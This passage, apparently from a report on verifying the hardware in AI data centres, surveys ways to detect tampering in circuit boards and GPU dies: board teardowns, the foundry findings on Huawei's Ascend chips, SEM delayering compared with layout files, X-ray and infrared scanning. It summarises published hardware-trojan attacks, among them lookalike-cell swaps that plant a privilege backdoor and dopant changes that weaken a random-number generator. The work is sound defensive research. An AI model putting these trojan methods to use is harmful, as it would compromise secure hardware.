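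| Identify parts and trace connections | Extra, missing or substituted parts; odd connections | Yes, unless inspectors remove parts | Scanner, electrical probes, chip documentation | Slow by hand; in-circuit tester from about $20,000 |
| Read memory chips | Altered firmware | Usually | Chip reader | Depends on the number of chips |
| X-ray | Hidden joints, inner wiring, buried parts | Usually, with some risk to memory and programmable logic | X-ray machine, ideally with CT | About an hour for an average CT scan |
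| Run and monitor | Unexpected power use, heat, radio signals or traffic | Yes | Power meter, thermal camera, radio receiver, network recorder | Thermal camera $2,000 to $20,000; months for a patient implant |

### Who made Huawei's Ascend chips

A teardown can also show who made a part, even when the paperwork is false or missing. The best example for AI hardware is Huawei's Ascend series, which competes with NVIDIA's GPUs in China. Since 2020, US sanctions have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Reports had said that the Chinese foundry SMIC made one model, the Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

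TechInsights then took apart at least one Huawei accelerator and found a 910B made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), which cited people familiar with TechInsights' unpublished report. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions and had never launched the 910B.

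A year later TechInsights examined several samples of the newer Ascend 910C and said publicly that TSMC had made their processor dies too. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC answered that these were the same dies TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not newer ones. By then the argument was about when, rather than whether, TSMC had made the dies.

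Laboratories can tell foundries apart because each manufacturing process produces features of particular sizes. For example, James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that a laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis measured the spacing of the finest wires in a Huawei phone chip made by SMIC at 32.5 nanometres. A laboratory with measurements from many known chips can presumably match an unknown chip to its process. This requires a powerful microscope and destroys the chip, but the maker can't disguise the process by putting a false label on the package.

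Examining the dies could not show how Huawei got them. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) attributes the explanation that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million dies to sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Identifying the foundry also doesn't show that it followed the design.

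### Innocent differences between boards

Inspectors who compare two boards will usually find differences, and most will have innocent explanations. River Loop notes that parts sometimes vary between units, and that vendors often leave spaces on a board empty because they use one design for several products. Manufacturers also fix mistakes, switch to cheaper compatible parts and forget to update their documents. The Ascend 910C samples varied too. *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025) reports that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts came from two separate samples.

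These differences cause false alarms, which take time to investigate. They also make it easier for an attacker to hide an implant. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* points out that the Supermicro board in Bloomberg's article had an empty space near the BMC and test points that could be useful for attaching an implant. An inspector could easily mistake an implant in that space for an optional part from another version of the board.

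If a difference turns out to be deliberate, the most likely motive is profit. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has described many ways to compromise hardware. According to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation* (2019), people usually use them to slip counterfeit or recycled parts into the supply chain, not to spy. FitzPatrick advises ruling out both engineering reasons and ordinary fraud before suspecting a spy.

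### Parts that look right

Boing Boing reports that Huang has shown an implant can look like any normal component. Hudson's implant replaced a resistor, so it didn't change the number of parts on the board.

X-rays help with some of these. The O.MG cable, a USB cable with a hidden computer that security testers use, has a second die under its main microcontroller. A CT scan revealed the die, which is practically invisible in a flat X-ray, according to Tom's Hardware's *O.MG USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics*. An inspector who took only a flat X-ray would probably have passed the cable.

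A replacement chip with the right markings is harder to catch, because inspectors usually identify a chip by the markings printed on it. Checking the package more closely may not help. Harrison and colleagues explain that datasheets rarely specify texture or marking details precisely enough, and that manufacturers allow considerable variation in the size and spacing of pins. An inspector strict enough to catch good fakes will therefore also reject some genuine chips.

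Attestation is a better check for a chip that holds a secret key. Inspectors have to test a simple part without a key, such as a voltage regulator, or open it and compare it with a known good one.

### Inspecting without a reference board

Most of these comparisons work best with a board that the inspector knows is clean. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) notes that this requires a trustworthy factory to make the board, and such a factory may not exist. The next best option is to compare boards from different batches, but this will miss a change made to the design before production, because every board will have it. NCC Group notes that an attacker needs wires to attach an implant to a finished board, but can avoid them by changing the design.

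*Parasitic Circus* also warns that checks based only on circuit or firmware information can miss physical changes, such as an extra connection between layers or a different board material. Electrical measurements can detect such changes, but normal manufacturing also causes slight differences between genuine boards.

Nobody knows how often board inspections miss real implants. Harrison and colleagues found that researchers usually test their methods on a few examples of their own choosing and do little to measure how subtle an attack can be. River Loop's negative result is therefore good evidence against an obvious extra chip on the boards it examined, but weaker evidence against a disguised one. River Loop also points out that the result doesn't apply to other boards from the same production line, so an operator has to decide how many servers to open.

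### What stays inside the package

Even a perfect board inspection covers only the packages and the connections between them. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features an attacker must change on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. An optical microscope or board X-ray that can find an added component won't show whether someone has altered a few of a GPU's billions of transistors.

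Measuring the running chip may not help either. Huang writes on his blog, Bunnie Studios, that adding a few kilobytes of hidden memory to even a small chip would not change the size of its die. The extra power use would be indistinguishable from normal manufacturing variation, and the memory could stay hidden from software until someone entered a secret sequence of inputs. The board would still match its layout file exactly, so comparing the two would not reveal the memory.

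## Taking chips apart and comparing them with their design

A laboratory can check whether someone has altered a chip's transistors by stripping the chip down to them, photographing them with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) and comparing the photographs with the GDSII file, the layout that the designer sent to the foundry. In the main public test of this method, inspectors found changes to single cells on chips with up to 1.5 million cells. They were looking only for circuitry that differed from the layout, so they didn't have to activate a trojan or guess what it does.

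The method destroys the chip and requires its design file, which the operator of an AI server doesn't have. A GPU is also several hundred times larger than the circuits in that test.

### From package to photograph

A chip's transistors lie beneath its metal wiring. A laboratory can reach them from the front by removing the wiring layer by layer, or from the back by removing the silicon underneath. Working from the back is quicker if the laboratory only needs to check the transistors.

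*From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. Laboratories first have to remove a chip's package. They usually dissolve plastic packages in acid, and they can mill off the metal lid that covers several dies in some advanced packages. They often cut through one sample to measure its layers before starting on another, so an inspection can use up more than one chip.

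Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, thinned their chips from the back with a computer-controlled milling machine, then etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide. Under a scanning electron microscope (SEM), the bottom layer of the chip appears as rows of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of transistors. The most useful features for identifying the cells are bright dots. These are vias, the vertical metal connections between layers, and most types of cell have their own pattern of them.

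One SEM image covers only a tiny area, so the microscope takes thousands of overlapping tiles and software stitches them together. The software then has to align the result with the GDSII file, which is fiddly because images taken from the back are mirror images of the layout. Stitching errors also made the rectangular chips look slightly trapezoidal, which Puschner and colleagues corrected with a perspective transformation.

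The layout file gives the position and type of every cell, so the software can cut out a picture of each one and label it with the type that should be there. It looks for added cells in the gaps between working cells, where designers put blank "filler" cells. Vias in a supposedly blank cell suggest that someone has put a circuit there.

To find replaced cells, the software compares the picture of each cell with that of another cell of the same type on the same chip. If the layout file lists a NAND gate but someone has substituted a NOR gate, some of the dots will normally be in the wrong places. The laboratory therefore needs the layout file but not a second chip known to be clean. It must still assume that the cell it uses as a model is unaltered.

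This check covers only the bottom layer. If an attacker left every cell alone and rerouted a wire in a higher layer, all the cells would still match the design. To catch that, a laboratory would have to strip and photograph each of the 20 or more wiring layers as well.

### A test with 40 planted changes

Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. Engineers name these generations by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning smaller features. A "red team" made ten changes per chip at random positions, adding four cells and replacing six. It edited the layout files rather than the silicon, which produces the same mismatch without the cost of manufacturing a sabotaged chip. A "blue team" received the files and the microscope images and had to find the differences.

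| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | About 34 hours | About 23 hours | About 53 hours | About 36 hours |
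| Analysis time | About 2 hours | About 3 hours | About 5 hours | About 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells and raised 517 false alarms. Dust and debris, which affected 161 cells, caused some of the false alarms. A person could check 517 suspicious cells in a day or two. Imaging took 146 hours in total.

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the most modern of the four. That chip also produced most of the false alarms. Six replacements are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, but a rate near half would be a serious problem on newer chips.

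Puschner and colleagues suggested that better microscopes and software would help, since their 28 nm images were noisy. But noise might not be the only problem, because even a perfect image can't distinguish two different cells if they have the same pattern of dots. The red team also chose its replacement cells at random, whereas a real attacker could choose ones that look like the originals.

### Different cells that look identical

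Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to find out how many such lookalikes there are. They first reduced the noise by lining up 50 examples of each type of cell and keeping only the dots that appeared in most of them. Then they compared every pair of types that had the same width but did different things. (An attacker can't easily swap cells of different widths, because the new one wouldn't fit.)

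The similarity score for a pair of cells is the fraction of their combined dots that match when one cell is laid over the other. In one example, 12 of the two cells' 16 dots matched, giving a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the dots don't distinguish the cells.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart, with scores averaging 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. But five pairs on the 28 nm chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. The closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.97.

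In nearly all the lookalike pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs for the same inputs. Four of the five pairs at 28 nm consist of an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. Swapping one cell for the other inverts the output without changing the wiring. By the paper's counts, about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip belong to these five pairs, so an attacker would have many places to make such a swap.

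To show what an attacker could do with such swaps, Dorschel and colleagues put a backdoor into the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Processors normally stop ordinary programs from reading protected memory, such as the areas that hold cryptographic keys. The backdoor changed the circuit that checks a program's privileges so that the check always passed. It took three swaps in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version.

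Dorschel and colleagues tested the designs in simulation and did not manufacture them. The backdoor is also rather crude. It has no trigger, so any ordinary program that tried to read protected memory would succeed, and someone might notice. They say a version that waited for a secret signal would need significantly more swaps. Still, an attacker would need only access to the layout file, either on its way to the foundry or once it arrived, and would not need help from anyone else at the foundry.

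### A better detector and its limits

Dorschel and colleagues also built a detector that flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better, whereas the original software flags a cell that looks unlike its supposed type. A stray bright spot makes a cell fit every type slightly worse, so it shouldn't make another type look like a better match.

The new detector found all 24 replacements from the 2023 test, including the three that the original had missed. It cut false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. At 40 nm, false alarms rose from 11 to 16. At 65 nm, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

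Finding all 24 is limited evidence, because those were still the red team's random swaps. When Dorschel and colleagues tried the new detector on the five lookalike pairs at 28 nm, it missed a large share of the swaps. It can't do much better if both cells in a pair have the same dots, and Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled person would either.

These results apply only to this kind of image. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would reveal some of the differences, but it would show little or no difference between gates like the 90 nm XOR and XNOR, whose contacts are in the same places. Electrical tests might also catch some swaps, but the paper includes no such tests.

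Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, which is plausible because tighter manufacturing constraints leave less freedom in how to draw a cell. But the evidence for a trend is limited to four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nm, and the 40 nm library had fewer close pairs than the older 65 nm one. The cells in a current GPU may be hard to tell apart, but the paper didn't examine any.

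Designers can avoid this problem with little effect on the chip by telling the design software not to use the lookalike cells. The software then builds the same logic from other cells. When Dorschel and colleagues banned nine types of cell from the 28 nm processor, the circuit grew by 0.013 percent, used 0.022 percent more power and lost 0.047 percent in timing. An attacker could still put a banned cell into the chip, but that cell would no longer resemble the one it replaced.

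Only the designer can fix lookalike cells, and only before manufacture. An operator can at most ask a GPU vendor whether it has checked its cell library for them, which would be reasonable given how little the fix costs.

### Trojans made from impurities

Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to a transistor's silicon to make it conduct. Dopants are either n-type or p-type, and a transistor needs the right kind in each place.

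Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how to sabotage an inverter by using the wrong kind of dopant. An inverter has one transistor that connects the output to the power supply and another that connects it to ground. The wrong dopant in the first transistor permanently connects the output to the power supply. The wrong dopant at one contact of the second cuts that transistor off from ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input, but the wiring and the outlines of the transistors are unchanged.

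They then applied the idea to a random-number generator based on the design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make secret keys. This generator's last stage scrambles a 128-bit random number using a second random number as the key. The trojan fixed every bit of the second number and all but 32 bits of the first.

The output still passed NIST's standard tests for randomness. But an attacker who knew the fixed bits would have only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities to try, which one computer can do in minutes. Without the trojan there would be at least 2¹²⁸. The generator's built-in self-test didn't help either, because it compares only a short checksum of the output, and the attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the wrong output has the right checksum. (This was an exercise on a design. It is no evidence that anyone has tampered with an Intel chip.)

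In a second example, the researchers changed the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit without changing its logic. The circuit still gave the correct output for every input, but someone who measured its power use in the right way could recover the key.

Becker and colleagues argued in 2013 that microscopes could reliably show metal, transistor gates and the outlines of active areas, but not dopants. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a scanning electron microscope (SEM) can distinguish differently doped areas. The SEM's beam leaves a charge on the chip's surface, and electrons flow through the silicon to cancel it. How easily they flow depends on the dopants, so contacts above differently doped areas differ in brightness.

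Sugawara and colleagues tested this on a chip whose maker had used the same dopant technique to hide its functions from competitors. The cells looked nearly identical under an optical microscope, but all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon could be told apart under a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

A laboratory can therefore see a dopant trojan, but it has to expose the contacts and magnify them more, which can require up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. Sugawara and colleagues note in their conference slides that the test chip came from a 180 nm process, which is very coarse by current standards. Dorschel and colleagues expect that good dopant images of a whole modern die would be costly and hard to make. Laboratories could reserve the technique for the most sensitive blocks, such as the random-number generator and the circuits that hold keys.

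### How long a GPU would take

The 2023 test gives a rough idea of the work involved in checking a GPU. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.962 mm², or about 37 hours per square millimetre. The H100's die is 814 mm²:

814 × 36 / 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours

That is about 3.5 years on one microscope running day and night. A two-die Rubin GPU would take about twice as long.

Both figures are too low because they assume features the size of those on a 28 nm chip. Finer features need smaller pixels. Halving a pixel's width quadruples the number of pixels, so at the same speed per pixel, 3.5 years would become 14.

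Larger chips also produce more false alarms. The 28 nm chip had 360 among 1,467,851 cells, a rate of about 0.025 percent. At the same rate, a GPU with two billion cells, a round figure assumed for this example, would have about 490,000. One person spending a minute on each would need roughly 8,200 hours, or four working years.

A laboratory could save time by imaging only part of the die. But an attacker who knew which part would put the trojan somewhere else, so the laboratory would have to keep its choice secret or vary it from chip to chip.

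### What faster microscopes change

Imaging is slow mostly because the microscope uses only one electron beam. ZEISS, a German microscope maker, sells the MultiSEM 706, which uses 91 beams in parallel. It can photograph a square millimetre in less than two minutes with pixels 4 nm wide. At that speed, imaging one layer of an H100 would take about 27 hours instead of 3.5 years.

*A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes an earlier prototype that photographed part of a graphics processor, capturing 1.7 billion pixels in 0.6 seconds. The table applies the published speeds to one layer of an 814 mm² die.

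| Equipment | Basis | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single beam, as in the 2023 test | 36 hours for 0.962 mm² | About 3.5 years |
| MultiSEM 706, 4 nm pixels | Under 2 minutes per mm² | Under 27 hours |
| MultiSEM 706, 1 nm pixels | Same time per pixel | Up to about 18 days |
| 331-beam prototype, 5 nm pixels | 0.6 seconds for about 0.04 mm² | About 3 hours, plus time to move the chip |

These are the manufacturer's best speeds, and results in practice are likely to be worse. The beam spends as little as 12.5 billionths of a second on each pixel of a MultiSEM image, and shorter exposures generally mean more noise, which made the 28 nm images hard to read. The times also exclude preparing the chip and re-imaging bad tiles. Even so, imaging a GPU is no longer obviously impractical, since photographing 20 wiring layers at 27 hours each would take about 23 days.

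The laboratory still has to expose each layer evenly across the whole die, and the layers in a modern chip are extremely thin. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The team ground the silicon until it was less than 5 micrometres thick, removed the rest with a gas, then stripped the layers beneath with a beam of argon ions. The ions make the surface give off ultraviolet light, which shows the operator when to stop.

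They could make out individual vias and wires with a ZEISS multi-beam microscope. But the gas also etched away the transistors, which are thin fins of silicon on chips of this generation, and left only the insulation around them. Some areas wore away more slowly than their surroundings, so pieces of one layer remained on top of the next. A laboratory can presumably work around both problems, but it can't expect equally good pictures from repeating the 2023 procedure on a newer chip.

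Published research on reverse engineering lags well behind chip manufacturing. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips with fin-shaped transistors, which went into production around 2012, and none on the newer transistor design that followed around 2022. Government and commercial laboratories may well be ahead of the published work, since they have the expensive equipment and little reason to publish.

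### What better software changes

The detector from Dorschel and colleagues would raise fewer false alarms. Its 91 false alarms at 28 nm correspond to about 124,000 on a chip with two billion cells, compared with 467,000 for the original check for replaced cells. The researchers also suggest checking the cells with the most doubtful matches first, so that a laboratory with a fixed budget spends it on the most likely trojans.

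Computing time is a smaller problem than microscope time. Finding the vias in the 28 nm images took 20 hours on a laptop. At the same rate, two billion cells would take about 27,000 hours, but the work is easy to divide, and a thousand similar computers could finish it in a little over a day. An AI company probably has that much computing power. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a conference talk about the 2023 test, Walendy, e7p and Becker likewise say that taking the images requires an advanced laboratory but ordinary hardware is enough to analyse them.

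Neural networks outperform older image processing at picking out wires, vias and other structures in the images, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026). *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes one system, SEM2GDS, that converts SEM images back into a layout file. A laboratory could then compare that file directly with the original design layout.

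A neural network trained on images of one chip often does badly on another, because materials, shapes and image quality vary. Companies rarely publish images of their chips, so researchers have little to train on. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that people will still have to correct the results by hand. They could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 30 papers that had released software or data, so buyers should be wary of high accuracy figures.

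*EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way around the shortage of training images. The designer would use empty space on the chip for a small extra circuit containing at least one copy of every type of cell. A quick electrical test would confirm that these copies work correctly, and the software would then use images of them as references for the rest of the chip. An advantage of this approach is that the references would come from the same factory and the same microscope session as the cells being checked.

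Their system would also take a quick, coarse picture first and return for close-ups only where needed. The target, not yet achieved, was to scan a 22 nm chip measuring 4 mm by 4 mm in less than a day, about ten times faster than existing methods. Even at that speed, an H100 would take up to 51 days.

### Making the layout harder to attack

Designers can also try to leave no room for a trojan by packing the layout tightly. This makes it harder for an attacker who modifies the finished layout to find space for extra gates, route their wires, and avoid slowing the original circuit so much that it fails its tests.

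*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested this idea on 7 nm designs, which are much closer to a current GPU than the 28 nm chip is. Four competing blue teams, totaling 23 chip designers, tried to protect a set of layouts, and a red team of three experts tried to insert trojans into them.

The defenders' layouts had to follow every manufacturing and timing rule, so a company could really build them. Neither side could rely on filler or spare cells, which would have made some attacks and defences trivial.

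Even the defenders' best layouts had some weaknesses that the red team could exploit. Hardening still helps because fitting a trojan into an awkward part of the chip takes more skill and time, and the attacker may have only a short period between receiving the layout and making the masks. But a vendor that hardens a layout still needs to inspect the chips.

Hardening also deals mainly with added gates, which were the easier changes to find in the 2023 test. Swapped cells take up no extra space, so a vendor would also need to ban cells that look alike.

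### Who could run the comparison

Since the foundry is the suspect here, only the vendor, or a laboratory it trusts with the layout file, can make the comparison. The vendor has good reason to catch a dishonest foundry, and it can ban lookalike cells in its next design. But the customer would have to trust the vendor's account of the result, and the comparison wouldn't detect functions that the vendor itself put in the design.

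An independent laboratory would be better for the customer, and it may not need all of the vendor's secret design information. Puschner and colleagues published a reduced version of their layout files, with anonymous cell names, that outsiders can use to rerun the detection. Their software uses the position, size and type of each cell. A vendor could give a laboratory a similar list without the wiring between the cells. The laboratory could then look for added and replaced cells, but not for rerouted wires.

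Such an arrangement would need a few precautions. The customer should choose the GPUs from its own deliveries, so that nobody can supply an untampered sample just for the test. The vendor should commit to the list before the laboratory starts, for example by publishing a hash of it, so that nobody can edit the list to fit the photographs. The laboratory should report whether the chip passed, how many alarms it investigated and how it explained them.

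Few laboratories could do this kind of inspection. Karadağ and colleagues write that sample preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, and that government agencies, defence contractors and a few specialised companies do most of the practical work. A government or a very large cloud company could probably pay for an inspection and persuade a vendor to cooperate. An operator with a few hundred servers would have to join other customers in requesting an inspection, or settle for photographing two of its own GPUs and comparing them with each other.

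## Scanning chips without destroying them

Taking a GPU apart to inspect it destroys it, so the GPUs in the racks have not been inspected this way and may differ from the ones that were. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes how a foundry could use a second set of masks to alter only a small part of an order, such as a few of the chips for a batch of bank cards. Inspectors who destroyed a handful of chips would probably miss the altered ones.

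X-rays, infrared light and magnetic sensors can all reveal something about a chip without dissolving it. X-rays give by far the sharpest images, but so far only of tiny areas, and preparing the chip for them usually ruins it. Infrared inspection is quick, cheap and harmless, but it can't show individual transistors.

Where a chip is inspected also matters. As Huang (2023) points out in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, strangers handle a chip on its way back from a laboratory, so somebody could swap it after the check. An ideal method would work on a chip already soldered to its board.

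### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through a whole chip, and their wavelength is short enough to reveal transistors. The difficulty is that no existing lens can focus them finely enough. In ptychography, software does the work of the lens:

1. A narrow beam of X-rays, with their waves in step, passes through a small patch of the sample. A detector behind it records how the X-rays scatter, which is called a diffraction pattern.
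2. A motor moves the sample by less than the width of the beam, and the detector records another pattern. Neighbouring patches therefore overlap.
3. Software searches for the one image that would produce all of the patterns.
4. The sample turns slightly and the process starts again, until there are images from enough angles for a CT model.

The overlap is needed because the detector loses half of the information. For beam position j, it records

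Iⱼ = |F(P · Oⱼ)|²

where P describes the beam, Oⱼ is the patch of the sample under it, and F is the Fourier transform, which gives the pattern that the scattered waves form at the detector. Squaring leaves the brightness of each wave but discards its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. Many different patches could explain a single pattern. But a wire in the overlap affects several patterns and has to look the same in all of them, which rules out nearly all the wrong answers.

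The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland holds the published record for resolution. It reached 15 nm in 2017 and 4 nm in 2024, on a piece of a modern commercial chip. According to the institute's *New X-ray world record*, the team had been stuck for years before it discovered that the X-ray beam was wobbling. The researchers replaced each long exposure with many short ones and added together those taken with the beam in the same position. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

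The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair. The researchers had cut it out of the chip with an ion beam, because a whole chip would absorb too many of the X-rays when turned edge-on to them. The method therefore requires damaging the chip. The institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* calls the X-ray measurement non-destructive but the sample preparation destructive.

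*Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* (Woo, 2020) describes laminography, a form of scanning for whole chips in which the chip is tilted so that it never turns edge-on. The researchers scanned an area 300 micrometres square on a chip from a 16 nm process, then zoomed in on a region 40 micrometres wide. They reached a resolution of 18.9 nm and could make out every layer of wiring. They first had to polish the silicon beneath the circuit down to 20 micrometres, and the two scans took 30 and 60 hours.

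A GPU is far too big for this. The H100's 814 mm² die is about 509,000 squares of 40 by 40 micrometres:

509,000 × 60 hours ≈ 30 million hours

Scanning an H100 with current X-ray imaging would take roughly 3,500 years. Brighter X-ray sources would make this much faster. Woo reports that the researchers estimate an improved system could image 300 by 300 micrometres in three hours. At that rate, scanning an H100 would take about three years, but the resolution would be only 50 nm, too coarse to check the finest wiring in a GPU.

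All of these scans used a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building. More than a dozen synchrotrons worldwide are powerful enough for this work, and chip inspectors have to share them with biologists and physicists. An upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron, due to finish in 2025, could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to an hour. A scan that fast would be very useful for examining a suspicious spot, but the sample would still be a fragment of a chip.

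### X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory

Smaller X-ray sources had improved by 2026 but had not replaced synchrotrons. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine et al., 2026) describes one of the best, which NIST built inside an electron microscope. The microscope's electron beam hits a thin film of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays from a spot less than 100 nm wide. The circuit is 10 micrometres from this spot and the detector is 256 mm away, so the circuit's shadow spreads out and is magnified 25,000 times at the detector.

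With a new detector, the team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, about 20 times faster than before. A fifth of the data gave almost the same picture, so two hours would have been enough. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, enough to show wires 160 nm wide, whereas commercial X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micrometre.

This is impressive for a tabletop machine, but the chip came from a 130 nm process, which is more than two decades old. The team had thinned it to about 12 micrometres, leaving six layers of the circuit. Even at two hours per scan, covering the area of an H100 would take about 500 years. Fonseca and colleagues expect to double the resolution with a better electron microscope, but write that synchrotrons will always be faster and sharper.

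### Infrared light through the back of the chip

The hardware designer Andrew Huang developed a much cheaper method, Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS), that doesn't show transistors. It photographs a chip through its silicon while the chip is still on the circuit board.

Silicon looks like metal but is transparent to infrared light. It absorbs photons with enough energy to knock an electron loose, about 1.1 electronvolts. Photons have less energy at longer wavelengths, and beyond about 1,100 nm they have too little to be absorbed, so the light passes through. Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they stop detecting light at about the same wavelength. Between 1,000 and 1,100 nm, enough light passes through the chip, and the sensor still detects enough of it, to form an image. Huang estimates that this image is about 100 times dimmer than one taken in visible light, which a brighter lamp and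 an exposure of a few seconds can make up for.

Infrared light enters through the back of the chip, bounces off the metal nearest the transistors and returns to the camera. The camera is an ordinary digital one, modified mainly by removing the filter that blocks infrared light. In a talk called *IRIS*, Huang put the cost at under €300 for a hand-adjusted version and about €5,000 for one that scans automatically. The automatic version covers a square millimetre in seconds, according to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on Huang's Bunnie Studios blog. At five seconds per square millimetre, scanning the H100's 814 mm² would take a little over an hour.

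This method is fast, but its resolution is limited to about 1 micrometre because a microscope can't show details much smaller than the wavelength of the light. A logic gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, and gates in a current GPU are smaller still. Huang could see separate gates on a 130 nm chip, and he hopes to count them automatically. On a 22 nm chip the gates blur together, but he estimates that an image can still rule out extra circuitry larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, each of which stores one bit.

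The back of the chip must also be bare silicon, preferably polished, with no plastic or paint on it. Many phone chips meet this requirement, as do large processors that sit face down on their packages. The silicon must be lightly doped, as TSMC's is, because heavily doped silicon scatters too much light. Huang suspects that Intel and the Chinese foundry SMIC use heavily doped silicon.

TSMC makes NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, so they are better candidates for scanning than the Intel processors beside them. An operator would still have to remove the heat sink and any lid, which the warranty is unlikely to cover. The memory would also be hard to inspect because its dies are stacked, and the camera would presumably see little below the top die in each stack.

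Future chips may block the light altogether. Manufacturers are starting to move the power wires to the back of the chip, where they form a layer of metal between the camera and the transistors. Intel already makes chips this way, and Samsung and TSMC plan to follow, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* concludes that two related optical tests are "no longer viable" on TSMC's version, A16, because too little light gets through. EDFA (2026), a magazine for engineers who investigate failed chips, reports that detectors working at longer wavelengths produce better images of chips with power wires on the back, but these detectors cost more.

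### Counting the memory in a 22 nm chip

An infrared image can show how much memory a chip has, even if it can't resolve individual bits. Huang demonstrated this in May 2026 in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, using the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip with partly public source code.

Malicious code can persist in hidden memory. A computer can overwrite all its known memory at startup to erase anything left from before, but this would miss the few hidden kilobytes that Huang warned about.

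They would still show up in an infrared image. Each block of memory cells needs circuits to select an address and to read and write the data, so even the smallest complete block is far larger than a micrometre. An inspector can count the blocks and compare the number with the source code. On the Baochip-1x, the numbers matched.

Somebody could also have enlarged an existing block. One of the Baochip's blocks stores 1,024 words of 32 bits. Each circuit along its edge serves four columns of cells, which makes it wide enough to see. There are 16 of these circuits on each side of the block, which confirms the 32 bits, and a wider block would need more of them.

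Extra rows are harder to rule out because the rows are invisible. Each row in this block holds four words, so there should be 1,024 / 4 = 256 rows. One more row would bring the total to 1,028 words. Ten address bits can select only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 words, so the larger block would need an eleventh bit and more selection circuitry, which should be noticeable. This argument holds if whoever changes the design has to use the foundry's standard memory blocks.

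A foundry insider could design a memory block with a hidden row of 4 × 32 = 128 bits, enough to store a copy of an encryption key. The attacker would also need space for the circuit that hides and uses the row. Huang calls the chance of seeing the row "a coin toss" in general, though he thinks it would probably be visible at 22 nm.

The image reduces the amount of memory that could be hidden on the chip from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes, which is very little room for a program, but it doesn't prove that the chip is clean.

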